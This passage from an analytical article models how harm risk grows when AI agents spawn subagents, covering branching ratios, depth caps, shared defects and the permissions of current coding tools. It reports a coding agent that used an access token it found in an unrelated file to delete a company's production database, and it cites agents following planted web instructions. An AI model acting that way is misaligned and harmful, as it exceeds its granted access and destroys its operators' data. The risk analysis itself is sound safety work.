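| 0.6 | 1.23% | 0.0025% |
| 0.9 | 4.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 9.68% | 0.45% |
| 1.1 | 21.2% | 17.6% |
| 1.4 | 51.86% | 51.10% |

Making each agent 500 times safer almost eliminates harm at a branching ratio of 0.6 but barely changes it at 1.4. These results are calculated, not measured in deployed agents.

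The floor rises from zero as the ratio passes one. *Finite-size scaling of survival probability in branching processes* (2014) describes this change in the chance of survival as continuous. At a ratio of 1.05 the floor is about 9%. An operator whose agents cause harm with probability 0.005 would therefore see risk rise steeply around a ratio of one, but without a jump.

The floor is lower if agents start permitted children in large batches, because, as in the earlier examples, fewer such trees keep growing.

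Staying below one doesn't by itself make a system safe enough. To keep the expected number of harmful agents, and so the probability of harm, below a target δ, the ratio must satisfy

ms ≤ 1 − p/δ

With p = 0.005 and a target of 1%, the ratio can be at most 0.5. An agent with three candidate children could then give permission to only one in six on average. If the target is below p, no ratio is low enough, because the root alone exceeds the target.

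Nobody has measured p for irreversible harm in ordinary use. As a rough comparison, *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models and found collateral damage in 1.5% of ordinary runs and 20.0% of runs that combined several hazards. If p were 20%, a single permitted agent would cause harm in a fifth of sessions, and a tree with a branching ratio of 0.6 would do so in about 35%. At that rate, limiting permissions would help, but even one permitted agent would be too dangerous for most purposes.

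### What a depth cap does to the floor

The floor comes entirely from trees that never end, so any depth cap removes it. With a cap, the expected number of permitted agents is finite and does not depend on p, and the probability of harm is at most p times that number.

The exact value comes from applying the equation one level at a time. Let h₀ = 1 − p be the chance of no harm from the root alone. Each further level then follows from the one before:

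h_L = (1 − p)ψ(h_(L−1))

At a ratio of 1.4, this gives:

| Depth cap | Expected permitted agents | Harm at p = 0.005 | Harm at p = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.1 | 3.4% | 0.007% |
| 5 | 16 | 7.5% | 0.016% |
| 10 | 99 | 28% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 2,926 | 51% | 2.8% |
| None | Infinite | 52% | 51% |

A cap at depth twenty makes almost no difference at p = 0.005, because a tree still growing at that depth has so many permitted agents that at least one has very probably caused harm. At p = 0.00001, the same cap is very effective. Each tenfold reduction in p offsets about seven more levels of depth.

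As with tree size, the threshold matters much less when depth is capped at a few levels. At p = 0.005, raising the ratio from 0.6 to 1.4 increases the chance of harm from 1.1% to 3.4% in a tree capped at three levels, and from 1.2% to 52% in an unlimited tree.

A depth cap is weak protection if agents start many children that have permission to act. If all 1,111 agents in the earlier Hermes example had that permission, the chance of harm at p = 0.005 would be 99.6%.

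### Defects that all agents share

Agents in one tree often use the same model, tools and software, so one defect can affect all of them. Wang gives a simple example in which a shared defect is present with probability γ and always causes harm. If there is no defect, the branching model applies as before. The total probability of harm is then

γ + (1 − γ)x

Suppose one session in a hundred has such a defect. At a ratio of 0.6, the probability of harm is 2.2% at p = 0.005 and still 1.0% at p = 0.00001. This floor has a different cause from the earlier one. It exists at every ratio, even for a single agent, and a depth cap doesn't lower it. Only fixing the defect or preventing the harmful action removes it. Nagaraj and Lee, who model harm spreading between agents, also treat a shared shock, such as a poisoned software dependency, separately from that spread.

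An intermediate case is a defect that makes harm more likely but not certain. If it raises each permitted agent's chance of causing harm to 10%, the floor is 0.1% for one agent, 0.2% at a branching ratio of 0.6 and 0.33% at 0.9, so reducing the number of permitted agents helps again.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested how often agents fail together. In each of 18,000 runs, one agent handed work to another, and a program checked whether each had broken a fixed rule. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90.0% of the runs in which at least one did. Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the link between their failures. Choosing that model from a different vendor made no significant further difference.

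When agents tend to fail together, harm occurs in fewer sessions but involves more agents at once. If two agents fail equally often and both fail in 90% of the runs where either does, the chance of at least one failure is only about 5% higher than for one agent alone. If failures were rare and independent, a second agent would nearly double that chance. In a tree of 100 permitted agents, each failing with probability p = 0.005, independent failures cause harm in 39% of sessions. If all 100 always failed together, harm would occur in only 0.5% of sessions, but every agent would cause it at once.

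For a given p, the independent model can therefore overstate how often anything goes wrong and understate how bad the worst sessions are. The experiment shows that failures can be strongly linked, but it doesn't give a value for γ because it measured broken rules rather than irreversible harm.

### Do current tools separate working from acting?

In Codex and OpenCode, s is close to one by default. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined which of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of credentials, different agents could bring about. In both tools, subagents could bring about every outcome that the main agent could, including OpenCode's Explore agent, whose role is only to look through code. In Gemini CLI, one type of subagent matched the main agent in most modes, another could only read, and a third could not bring about any of the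 outcomes.

If every child can do what its parent can, the two ratios, m and ms, are equal. Approval prompts can lower s, because a child may need a person's consent to act. In Codex's "Ask" mode, 279 of the 597 achievable outcomes required the user's approval, for both the main agent and its subagents. But Chen and colleagues point out that people accept most such prompts.

Claude Code's built-in subagents also inherit the main conversation's permission rules, although most have fewer tools. According to Anthropic, the Explore agent can't use the tools that write or edit files. Whether this makes it isolated depends on the harm. If the danger is a leak of confidential data, an agent that can read the data already counts as permitted.

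Isolation also has to work in practice. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes a coding agent at the car rental platform PocketOS that was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When its credentials didn't match, it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's production database and backups. The case involved a single agent and no delegation, but that agent could act well beyond the staging environment.

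The probability s should therefore include children that can escape isolation. Suppose m = 3 and s = 0.3, for a ratio of 0.9. If one in twenty of the supposedly isolated children can get out and then behaves like a permitted agent, the ratio becomes

3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 1.005

A small leak is enough to cross the threshold.

The formula ms is also valid only if every permitted child has a permitted parent. If every agent, isolated or not, starts three children, and each child gets permission with probability 0.2, the expected number of permitted agents triples with each generation, even though ms is only 0.6. By depth three, the tree has 8.8 permitted agents on average instead of 2.2. The software would have to refuse permission to every descendant of an isolated agent to keep ms as the relevant ratio.

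### Isolated agents still use compute and influence others

Even perfect isolation doesn't limit cost. If only the children of permitted agents can get permission, each with probability 0.2, then an average of 2.4 agents in the earlier tree of 364 have it, but the operator pays for all 364. Without a cap, the permitted agents would die out, but the isolated ones would keep multiplying until money or computing capacity ran out. Wang therefore recommends separate limits on compute and on the number of agents running at once.

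Isolated agents can also affect what permitted agents do, because they return results to a parent that may act on them. Wang's model leaves this out by assuming that an agent's chance of causing harm doesn't depend on how many children it has. That assumption is doubtful if a child can return malicious instructions, for instance from a web page. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, agents followed such planted instructions in 11.1% of the runs where they were the only hazard.

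Suppose 1% of isolated children return a malicious instruction, and a permitted parent follows each one with probability 11.1%. If the instructions work independently, a parent with three isolated children has a 0.3% chance of following at least one, while a parent with fifty has about a 5% chance.
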